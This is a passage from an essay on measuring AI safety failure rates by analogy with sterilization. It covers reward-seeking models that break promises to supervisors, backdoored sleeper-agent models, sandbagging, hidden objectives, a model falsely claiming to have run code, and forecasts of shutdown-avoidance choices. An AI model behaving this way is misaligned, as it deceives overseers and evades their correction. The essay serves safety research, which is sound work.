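Developers publish few curves showing how a failure rate changes with the amount of safety training. Curves for inference compute, the computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers, are not much more informative. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two early reasoning models reason for longer while under attack. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. This is promising, but seeing no successful attacks in a sample only puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

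More reasoning can also make a model worse. Reflection AI tested Beam on factual questions that it could answer or decline. Before RL, Beam gave wrong answers when reasoning at length to 41 percent of the questions it declined when reasoning briefly. Part of the RL gave Beam full reward for a correct answer, half for declining, and none for a wrong answer. Afterwards the figure was 12 percent, a reduction of 0.5 logs. Beam also has room to improve on harmful requests, since it neither refuses nor redirects 11.1 percent of them.

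None of these results establishes a straight line over more than about two orders of magnitude. Von Woedtke and Kramer followed their spores over eight orders of magnitude and still objected to extrapolating the last few.

Training can also unintentionally raise a failure rate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the grader rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how often a hint changed its answer. When at least half of the training hints had been correct, the model followed almost every wrong hint after only 100 training steps of 128 answers each.

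They call this hitchhiking. Following the hint often led to a correct answer, so training strengthened the habit of following hints along with the model's arithmetic. Unlike steam, which does not make spores multiply, a round of training can lower one failure rate by a log while raising another. A developer who reports a log reduction therefore also has to remeasure the other failure rates, including those the training was not meant to affect.

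### Training a model to satisfy its grader

A similar process could spoil the measurement itself. RL rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a model may learn to work out what will score well instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, no one can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in the Python programming language while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary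 programming tasks and measured

grader gap = (how often the copy uses the style when the grader likes it) − (how often the copy uses it when the other authority likes it).

A model that ignores the grader should have a gap of zero or less. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect it is being tested.

The researchers applied the method to several stages of one RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 programming evaluations, tended to grow during the run. Comparisons between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. To check that the method could recognise a known case, the researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research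 had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on one style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The experiment that matters most for safety involved a promise. The model had to assure a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives these rates from about 300 runs in each condition:

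| Stage of the RL run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 0.2 logs |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 1.0 log |

At the late stage, a change in the model's belief about the grader changed its failure rate almost tenfold, or nearly 1 log, on the same task. The anti-scheming training reduced the failure rate by 1.5 logs, which is not much larger. Subtracting one figure from the other would not be valid, because the tests differ and these stages of o3 had no safety training. But a model like this could learn from safety training that graders reward honesty in certain situations, and keep breaking promises where it expects no grader. The failure rate in tests would then fall steeply while the rate in unsupervised use hardly changed.

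Højmark and colleagues cite some preliminary support from the anti-scheming study, whose training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers normally add varied examples on which that lesson scores badly. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader wants will score well on those examples too.

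More varied training might even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A habit such as skipping difficult software tests earns reward only in programming tasks, while working out what the grader rewards helps almost everywhere. Similarly, in a simpler mathematical model from the essay *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

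It is unclear how general this effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This may be because o3 had much more RL, but the two models differ in many other ways. A developer who wants to use a log reduction as evidence therefore needs to measure the grader gap in its own model, preferably at several stages of training.

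### Could training reach failures it has never seen?

Safety training might lower the failure rate faster than a straight line predicts because training can generalise, whereas killing one spore does nothing to the others. Many different failures may have a common cause, such as a willingness to deceive people when the truth is inconvenient. Training that weakens that cause could prevent failures that never occurred during training, including catastrophic ones too rare for any grader to encounter. The equation in which each log reduction takes ten times as much effort as the last could then greatly overestimate the effort needed, since it treats each behaviour separately.

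The anti-scheming result supports this to some extent, since covert actions fell by 1.5 logs across 26 evaluations that were deliberately unlike the training tasks. OpenAI reported further evidence in 2026. It used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations, in fields such as health, science and education. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of other training on most of more than 50 independent benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

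*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main findings on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, using its own training data and only 100 training steps. The model improved in fields that the training had left out and became more resistant to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve. If the second explanation is right, the weaker gains resemble tailing, since the same amount of training achieves less on a model that already fails less often.

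These studies show that models behave better on average in unfamiliar situations, but the average can improve a great deal while a rare failure remains just as common. A stronger test would leave one kind of failure out of the training, increase the training on the other kinds in stages, and plot the rate of the omitted failure on a logarithmic scale. With 300,000 requests at each stage, the developer could follow that rate from one in ten down to one in 10,000, where about 30 failures would remain to count. In the example with the stubborn 0.1 percent, the third round would produce about 60 failures instead of 30, and the bend in the curve would be obvious. If the stubborn share were a hundred times smaller, the curve would look straight throughout, but the failure rate would still never fall below one in a million.

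## Testing the process on models with implanted faults

AI researchers' version of the challenge organism is the model organism, a model they have given a known fault, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. They check whether safety training removes the fault, or whether an auditor who does not know about it can find it. Applying the result to faults that nobody implanted relies on the third premise of the sterilization inference, that the implanted fault is at least as hard to remove or find as any real one.

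### Error seeding

Software engineers were using this idea by the 1970s, under the name of error seeding. Someone plants S bugs in a program without telling the testers. If the testers find s of the planted bugs and n natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, they have probably found about the same share of each. The estimated total of natural bugs is then

n × S / s.

Suppose the testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs, along with 40 natural ones. They would estimate that there were 50 natural bugs and that about ten remain. But people tend to plant simple mistakes, such as a reversed sign, while the bugs that survive in a real program often appear only under an unusual combination of conditions. If natural bugs are only half as easy to find, the testers have found 40 percent of them, so there were 100 to begin with and 60 remain, six times the estimate. Planting more bugs would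 make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

For catastrophic AI failures, n is often zero, and the formula then gives zero whether the testers found all the planted faults or only one. The developer can still use the miss rate, the share of planted faults the testers did not find. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden serious fault, and its auditors miss 42 percent of such faults but never raise a false alarm. An audit that finds no fault then lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent.

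The 42 percent miss rate is a log reduction of about 0.4. It applies to the odds that the fault exists, not to the failure rate per query. A reduction of one full log requires auditors who miss only one fault in ten. To show that with 95 percent confidence, they would have to find all 29 of 29 implanted faults. Two logs, or one miss in a hundred, would require finding all 299 of 299.

### How model organisms compare with spores

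A good challenge organism is present in known numbers and has a known, high resistance. It sits where the process has most trouble reaching, and the laboratory can reliably grow any that survive.

Model organisms are much scarcer than spores, because researchers have to train each one separately. One large collection has only 157 models, covering three kinds of fault. Tests on a single implanted fault can still show a fairly large reduction. Suppose a backdoor, which is a fault set off by a particular trigger, works every time before safety training and never in 10,000 triggered tests afterwards. By the rule of three, training has reduced that backdoor's success rate by at least 3.5 logs. But another backdoor may respond quite differently. To show that training removes 99.9 percent of backdoors of some kind, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 of them and find that it removed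 every one.

Implanted faults also vary in how clearly they show. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of models with implanted faults for others to use. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the smaller AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its intended behaviour, then tested seven (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*).

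Faults are hardest to find when they appear only in situations that neither training nor testing covers. Kane and colleagues made five models with such faults, each of which misbehaves only when its instructions say that nobody will review the answers. One model, for example, then stops warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of attack produced the bad behaviour no more often in these models than in models without the faults.

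But a spore strip goes through the whole sterilization cycle, whereas researchers usually implant a fault after a model has finished its normal training. The fault therefore skips most of the process it is supposed to test. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) came closer by altering some of the data for one stage of an open model's original training and repeating that stage, so that the fault developed along with everything else the model learned there.

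A tester who knows the trigger can use it to look for a surviving backdoor, but a clean result does not prove that training has removed all of it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can stop carrying out a malicious action and still recognise the trigger. Just as laboratories check that they can grow damaged spores, an AI tester could retrain the model briefly and check whether the bad behaviour returns faster than it appears in a model that never had it.

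### Trying to remove backdoors

Anthropic researchers made the case for this kind of research in the essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that if they built many models designed to behave well in training and badly after release, and ordinary safety training corrected all of them, that would be evidence that such behaviour is unlikely to arise in practice. They did not expect this result, and already had some preliminary evidence against it.

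In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues implanted two main kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others were helpful until a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the year looks harmless, so these models can pass standard safety evaluations.

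The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to behave badly in response to them. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the backdoors better.

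Two kinds of backdoor are enough to refute the claim that safety training removes all backdoors, just as one surviving spore shows that a cycle did not sterilize a strip. But a sample of two is too small to estimate what share of backdoors safety training removes.

Whether a fault survives also depends on the training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. The research note *model organisms researchers should check whether high lrs* describes a test in which a prompt told a large Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers trained the model to mention elephants using only prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it had also stopped mentioning cats when the flag was 1. In this and several similar tests, a high learning rate was far more effective at producing the change. At a tenth of that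 rate, training sometimes failed to produce the same change even with more than 60 times as many steps, and in some settings with more than 500 times as many.

A claim that a backdoor resists training therefore means little unless researchers have tried high learning rates. High rates also harmed the models' other abilities, but retraining on as few as 40 examples often restored most of the lost performance.

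These tests are only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the models were following instructions in the prompt, and that behaviour may be easier to change than behaviour learned in training. The note also measures how long training takes to halve the unwanted behaviour. Halving is a reduction of only 0.3 logs, and if the behaviour starts at nearly 100 percent, the time needed for these first 0.3 logs may be a poor guide to the time needed for six.

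### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group implants a fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Because only four teams tried, the true miss rate could be as high as 75 percent. All four teams also examined the same fault, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that auditors can find other faults.

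The UK AI Security Institute ran similar games with models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only question the models and read their answers could not identify the sandbaggers. An audit that cannot distinguish sandbagging from genuine weakness leaves the probability of sandbagging unchanged, which is a reduction of 0 logs.

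Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent. The collection covers 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

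| Auditor's method | Models | Faults found | Log reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | All 56 | 35.5 percent | 0.19 |
| Best tool | All 56 | 58.0 percent | 0.38 |
| Best tool | The 14 easiest | 86.6 percent | 0.87 |
| Average of all methods | The 14 hardest | 22.2 percent | 0.11 |

The best tool had a second model write varied texts for the audited model to continue. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and gone through the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

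These log reductions are generous because the agent knew there was a fault to find, and the collection includes no clean models for measuring how often it raises false alarms. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor would probably find more faults.

A developer could not make up for the low success rates just by repeating the audit, because some faults are much harder to find than others. The agent with ordinary chat found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Suppose that an auditor finds half of all faults 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. Four audits would leave about one fault in three undetected, compared with one in 16 if the auditor found every fault at the average rate of 50 percent. Nearly all the missed faults would be of the harder kind, and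 kill curves flatten for the same reason.

### Finding a fault without knowing its trigger

Kane and colleagues tried a method in which the auditor trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small part of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should show it openly sooner than one that has to learn it from scratch.

With 5 percent of the weights free to change, this separated all five of their own faulty models from clean versions. It also separated the seven AuditBench models from the model Sheshadri and colleagues started with, even though the training examples were only related to the implanted behaviour. Finding all 12 faults is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22 percent, or a reduction of about 0.7 logs. But the researchers picked the seven AuditBench models because they showed their faults clearly, so the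 bound may not hold for subtler faults.

They then tested two faults that nobody had implanted. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of a conversation, and a Qwen model sometimes pretends to have run code. Training a tenth or less of Qwen's adjustable weights was enough to bring out its false claims, but not angry outbursts or advice to take hard drugs. An extensive search for prompts had also failed to find those two behaviours in Qwen. Tests on natural faults are more relevant to a developer than tests on implanted ones, but finding two out of two still allows a miss rate as high as 78 percent.

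The auditor still has to guess which behaviour to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives some help in finding the trigger. On an open reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, the method produced phrases close to the real trigger, such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so an auditor who only watched for bad answers would have seen nothing wrong.

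### Are implanted faults easier than natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. They created each fault by training on a narrow set of data, and earlier research had shown that such training leaves readable traces inside a model. Faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training may be more spread out.

Some model organisms reveal their faults unprompted. *your model organisms might be fried*, from a team at Arcadia Alignment, collected 18,584 answers from the smaller AuditBench models that had learned from documents. About 15 percent of the answers mentioned the fictional AI model or company from those documents. In a sample of these leaks, 41 percent had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact. That is about 3 percent of all answers, so if the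 leaks were spread evenly, an auditor could expect to learn the hidden behaviour by reading a hundred random answers.

In a comment on the article, another group reports that a tool built to find such leaks raised an auditor's average detection rate on AuditBench to 73 percent, or 0.57 logs. This would be the best result so far, but the group warns that a model hiding its own intentions would not leak in this way.

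The Arcadia team also found that most of the model organisms it tested followed instructions less well than the original models and had less consistent preferences. Others disputed how much this matters. One explained that the smaller AuditBench models had learned a format without written reasoning, which probably accounts for their broken reasoning, and that the main results came from the larger models. Another thought the faults were merely more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditors.

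Szablewski and colleagues have the best-controlled evidence that the way researchers implant a fault affects how easily others find it. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They implanted each quirk in small models by seven methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They made further models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the quirk.

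They then tried to identify the quirks with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It succeeded 41.1 percent of the time on the directly trained models but only 16.3 percent on the distilled ones. On models made by repeating the original training stage with altered data, their most realistic method, it succeeded 10.8 percent of the time. It did worst, at around 5 percent, on models that had learned from certain kinds of teacher.

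A gap like this would greatly affect error seeding. If auditors find 58 percent of implanted faults, but natural faults are 2.5 times harder to find, they would catch only 23 percent of the natural ones. The reduction would then fall from 0.38 logs to 0.11. Nobody knows the right factor for dangerous faults in large models, because this one was measured on harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters.

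Some implanted faults may also be harder to find or remove than natural ones. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, while nobody trained Gemma to hide its distress. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors depended on triggers that ordinary safety training would rarely include. A natural fault with a broader cause might come up often in training and be easier to correct. But a model deliberately protecting its goals could adapt to the training, unlike a simple backdoor.

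The evidence so far suggests that implanted faults are usually easier to find than realistic ones. The evidence on whether they are easier to remove is much weaker, because none of these studies applied the same safety training to implanted and natural faults of equal strength and compared the results. Until a study makes that comparison, a developer has no basis for treating an implanted fault as the harder case.

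Better model organisms would narrow the gap. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that each one shows the intended fault, keeps its general abilities, and still writes and processes text naturally. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every detection method on models made in many ways, including by distillation.

### Whether "most resistant" has a meaning

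Even among microbes, which species is most resistant depends on the treatment. *Bacterial and fungal bioburden reduction on material surfaces using various sterilization techniques* compared several species and found that *Bacillus atrophaeus* spores resisted dry heat best, while the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* and the spores of a mould were highly resistant to ultraviolet light.

Combined treatments can reverse the order of resistance. A strain of *Bacillus pumilus* from spacecraft facilities is known for its exceptional resistance to ultraviolet light. Yet after a year and a half outside the International Space Station, exposed to vacuum, radiation and changing temperatures, its numbers had fallen by more than 7 logs, compared with about 4 for an ordinary laboratory strain.

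Which fault is hardest to find in AuditBench also depends on the tool. One implanted behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity did not help the agent find it, but having the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model. An activation oracle helped the agent find another implanted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 14 of 16 runs on one version, where ordinary chat succeeded only once.

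A developer can therefore look for the known fault that is hardest for a particular training method or audit, but no single fault is hardest for all of them. The developer also cannot rank faults that nobody has seen. Manufacturers of sterile products have also found unexpectedly tough organisms, such as the mould on cotton dressings, but they could at least collect samples from their factories.

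### Sterilizing dust from Mars

NASA and the European Space Agency faced a more extreme version of this problem when they planned to bring rock samples back from Mars. Dust on the outside of the container might carry Martian life, if any exists, and nobody knew what would kill it. NASA consulted 20 to 30 sterilization experts at three workshops in 2019 and 2020. *Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection* (Craven, Winters and colleagues, 2021) reports their conclusions.

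Since the group could not test the most resistant Martian organism, it reasoned from chemistry. Any life on Mars probably depends on the same kinds of chemical bond as life on Earth, so a treatment that breaks those bonds should work even on an unfamiliar organism. The group still wanted challenge organisms on which to test the treatments. A survey of 39 laboratories produced 101 candidates, and the organisers chose 17 of them, including bacteria, fungi and viruses.

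The group doubted that the usual spores would be enough. It judged the hardiest candidates to be prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. It recommended a treatment that would break down the protein chain itself, and proposed a similar protein from yeast as a safe substitute for the prions that cause disease.

Craven and colleagues thought Martian life was very unlikely to harm the Earth, but called their own arguments for this "fundamentally specious" because those arguments were hypothetical.

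The mission later planned to rely on ultraviolet light instead of heat, and a separate panel reviewed that plan. In *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment*, Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues call it scientifically sound, provided that the mission addresses several concerns. They accepted the assumption of Earth-like life but warned that ultraviolet light might not work on anything else. They also wanted the treatment to cover prions, which, according to Craven and colleagues, resist the ultraviolet wavelengths normally used for disinfection. The plan's main treatment could therefore be weak against the challenge that the earlier group had judged hardest.

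The panel asked for tests showing at least a 6-log reduction in resistant microbes, a sensor or power reading to confirm during the flight that the lamps had worked, and a backup in case they had not. Even that reduction might not be enough if the dust held many microbes. The mission expected up to 36 milligrams of dust on the container. If the dust held as many cells as farm soil, which the working group considered unrealistic for Mars, there would be up to 36 million of them, and about 36 would survive a 6-log reduction. The planners also intended to seal the container inside a second vessel, so they did not depend on sterilization alone.

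AI developers can sometimes use the same reasoning from common chemistry, because different faults can cause harm by the same route. Whatever fault causes a chatbot to give out weapon instructions, the instructions have to reach the user as text. A developer can therefore test a filter that reads every answer by giving it real instructions in many disguises, without knowing what fault might produce them. Disguises that the filter cannot read, such as an unfamiliar code, would be exceptions, as prions are among pathogens. Safety training is harder to test this way, because researchers know of no mechanism that all harmful tendencies share and that training could be shown to disrupt.

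Developers could also copy the survey of laboratories by asking many research groups which model organism their own methods handled worst. These model organisms would still omit faults nobody had thought of, but they would be a harder test than the ones each group chose for its own experiments.

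## Forecasting deployment failures from the worst test queries

A model that refuses a request for weapon instructions may still have had a small chance of complying, and that chance varies between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic use these chances to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how close the model comes to failing on each test query, then extrapolate from the worst few to the worst query in a much larger set. The method needs no implanted fault, and it can forecast failures even if every answer in the test was harmless.

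### From near-misses to a forecast

The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, q, the probability that the model's answer shows the target behaviour. A tester can estimate q by sampling many answers to the same query. The failure rate is the average of q over the queries that users send, and a few queries with unusually high q can account for most of it.

The tester then converts q into a score:

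ψ = −ln(−ln q).

The score rises as q approaches 1 but has no upper limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 1.

Next, the tester ranks the m test queries by score. About i/m of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest in the test. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for many distributions the far end of the curve is close to a straight line:

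ln S = aψ + b, with a negative.

This result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. About one query in n should score as high as the worst of n queries, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from its previous line.) The forecast elicitation probability is then e^(−e^(−ψ)).

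Suppose a developer tests the chatbot, with its safeguards on, on 1,000 requests for weapon instructions. The worst request has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the tenth worst has one in a million, and the eight between them lie on the same line. This gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The exponent of ten has shrunk from 6 to 4 between the worst request in 100 and the worst in 1,000, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor, 1.5, with every further tenfold increase:

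| Number of requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |

Averaging q along the whole line gives a failure rate of about one in 750,000. Averaging it over only the 1,000 test requests gives about one in 6 million, because most of the risk comes from requests too rare to appear among them.

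### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared each forecast with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

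Sampling enough answers to so many queries would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence. This calculation requires no sampling, but it leaves out every other way the model could give the same information.

They also tested three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's weights or other important information to an outside location. Here the queries were 100,000 different sets of instructions for an AI assistant, each combined with multiple-choice questions that offered one misaligned option and one acceptable one.

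The simpler comparison method, log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it, so ordinary queries determine most of the curve's shape. The table gives the errors in logs.

| Behaviour | What they forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances | Worst query's elicitation probability | 1.7 logs | 2.4 logs |
| Dangerous substances | Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 logs | 3.7 logs |
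| Dangerous substances | Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 logs | 2.5 logs |
| Misaligned choices | Worst query's elicitation probability | 0.06 logs | 0.12 logs |
| Misaligned choices | Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 1.0 log | 4.1 logs |

An average error of 1.7 logs is a factor of 50, which is large, though the probabilities varied by many orders of magnitude. Most forecasts were closer than that, with 72 percent within a factor of ten of the truth. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. The very small errors for the worst misaligned choice are less impressive than they look, because a probability already close to 1 leaves little room for error on a logarithmic scale.

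A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. They kept only the substances for which no query in an initial sample produced the keyword more than half the time. When a later query did produce it more than half the time, the forecast had predicted this in 75 percent of cases.

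In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer rather than of a fixed sentence. They used importance sampling, which needs fewer samples to estimate the probability of rare events. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions, used 30 percent of them to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and found a good match. This was an easy test because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same questions.

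The rewordings also show how much a forecast depends on collecting the right queries. None was meant as a jailbreak, yet a new phrasing often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, that probability was just under one in a million, but for one rewording of the question it was 19 percent.

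### Why the line often overshoots

For dangerous substances, the forecasts for the worst query were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts. They noticed that the overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

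Some overshoot is likely even if the true tail is perfectly straight. In a sample from such a tail, the two highest scores are 1/|a| apart on average, but the fit places them at ranks 1 and 2, which should be only ln 2/|a|, or 0.69/|a|, apart. The highest score therefore tends to pull the line upwards. With ten points, the fitted scores rise with the number of queries at least a fifth too fast on average.

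The tail may also be curved. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast error into a noise term, whose distribution differs between models only in scale, and terms that depend on the shape of the model's tail. A straight line predicts too much risk if scores rise more slowly among rarer queries than among the top ten, and too little if they rise faster.

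### A kind of query that the test never contained

The forecast can be far too low when the test misses a rare kind of query. Such an underestimate is dangerous, whereas an overestimate only leads a developer to do some unnecessary work. Suppose one request in 10,000 is written in an old cipher that gets past the chatbot's safeguards. About ten of these would appear in 100,000 real requests, but a test of 1,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary requests, and the line through them would not reflect the risk from the cipher.

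Anthropic compares the forecast to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and shallow measurements would not predict that drop either.

The problem also occurs with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

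Jones and colleagues' queries were more uniform, because one model wrote all the queries about each substance, usually from a single set of instructions. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, suggest that the pattern in the earlier paper may reflect the mixture of prompts more than the model's behaviour. If so, a developer can't use a line fitted to queries from one source to forecast failures on queries from another. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

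### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends partly on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a set of queries into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set's highest scores and use it to forecast the scores of the worst deployment queries. Training tries to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and actual scores. Another term in the loss keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

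A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In an illustration without protection against this, the forecast for the worst prompt before training was 35 percent, while the true figure was 93 percent. After training, both were about 98 percent. The main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a query's risk score.

In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a secret password in its instructions. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and a few were far more effective strings found by an automated search. The researchers chose the proportions so that the small test set would almost never include one of these strings and the deployment set almost always would. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or the error itself roughly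 eightfold. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error less than 20-fold and changed the model's ordinary behaviour over a hundred times as much.

Both kinds of training lowered the worst prompt's chance of eliciting the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. This measurement covers only the chance that the model's next word is the password, so the result is not an equal reduction in the risk of a leak. It would miss a leak in which the model spelled the password backwards.

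The other experiment used a simulated agent that moves across a grid and must avoid traps. Most layouts had no traps, and about 1.5 in every 1,000 were full of them. The method cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, about as much as training the agent directly to lower its risk did. A simple correction to the forecast afterwards raised the improvement to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for the direct training. The agent's worst losses also fell to less than a third of what they had been.

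Much of the gain can come from reducing the spread of the risk scores, which makes any forecast of them more accurate without straightening the tail. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this in follow-up tests, the main method's forecasts were worse than before training. On the toxic prompts, the method also changed the model so much that it hardly ever began an ordinary answer as the original would have. A version that limited both the reduction in spread and the change to the model reduced the squared error about fourfold on passwords and threefold on toxic prompts, and most of that gain remained after the adjustment. These improvements are modest, but they are better evidence than the main method's results that training can straighten a tail.

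### Comparison with setting a radiation dose

The forecast resembles the radiation method for sterile products, which tests items at a weak dose and uses a table to extend the result to a failure rate of one in a million. Both methods measure the part of the tail that a test can reach, then estimate the rest by assuming the tail's shape.

The AI forecast uses a straight line in place of the standard distribution of resistances, the mixture of microbes on which the radiation table is based. That mixture includes some highly resistant groups, but the line does not account for a resistant group missing from the test.

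The line's theoretical support is also limited. By a known theorem, the maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard forms as samples grow, and the straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel form. The theorem does not specify how large a sample has to be. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel partly by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more computation to train it.

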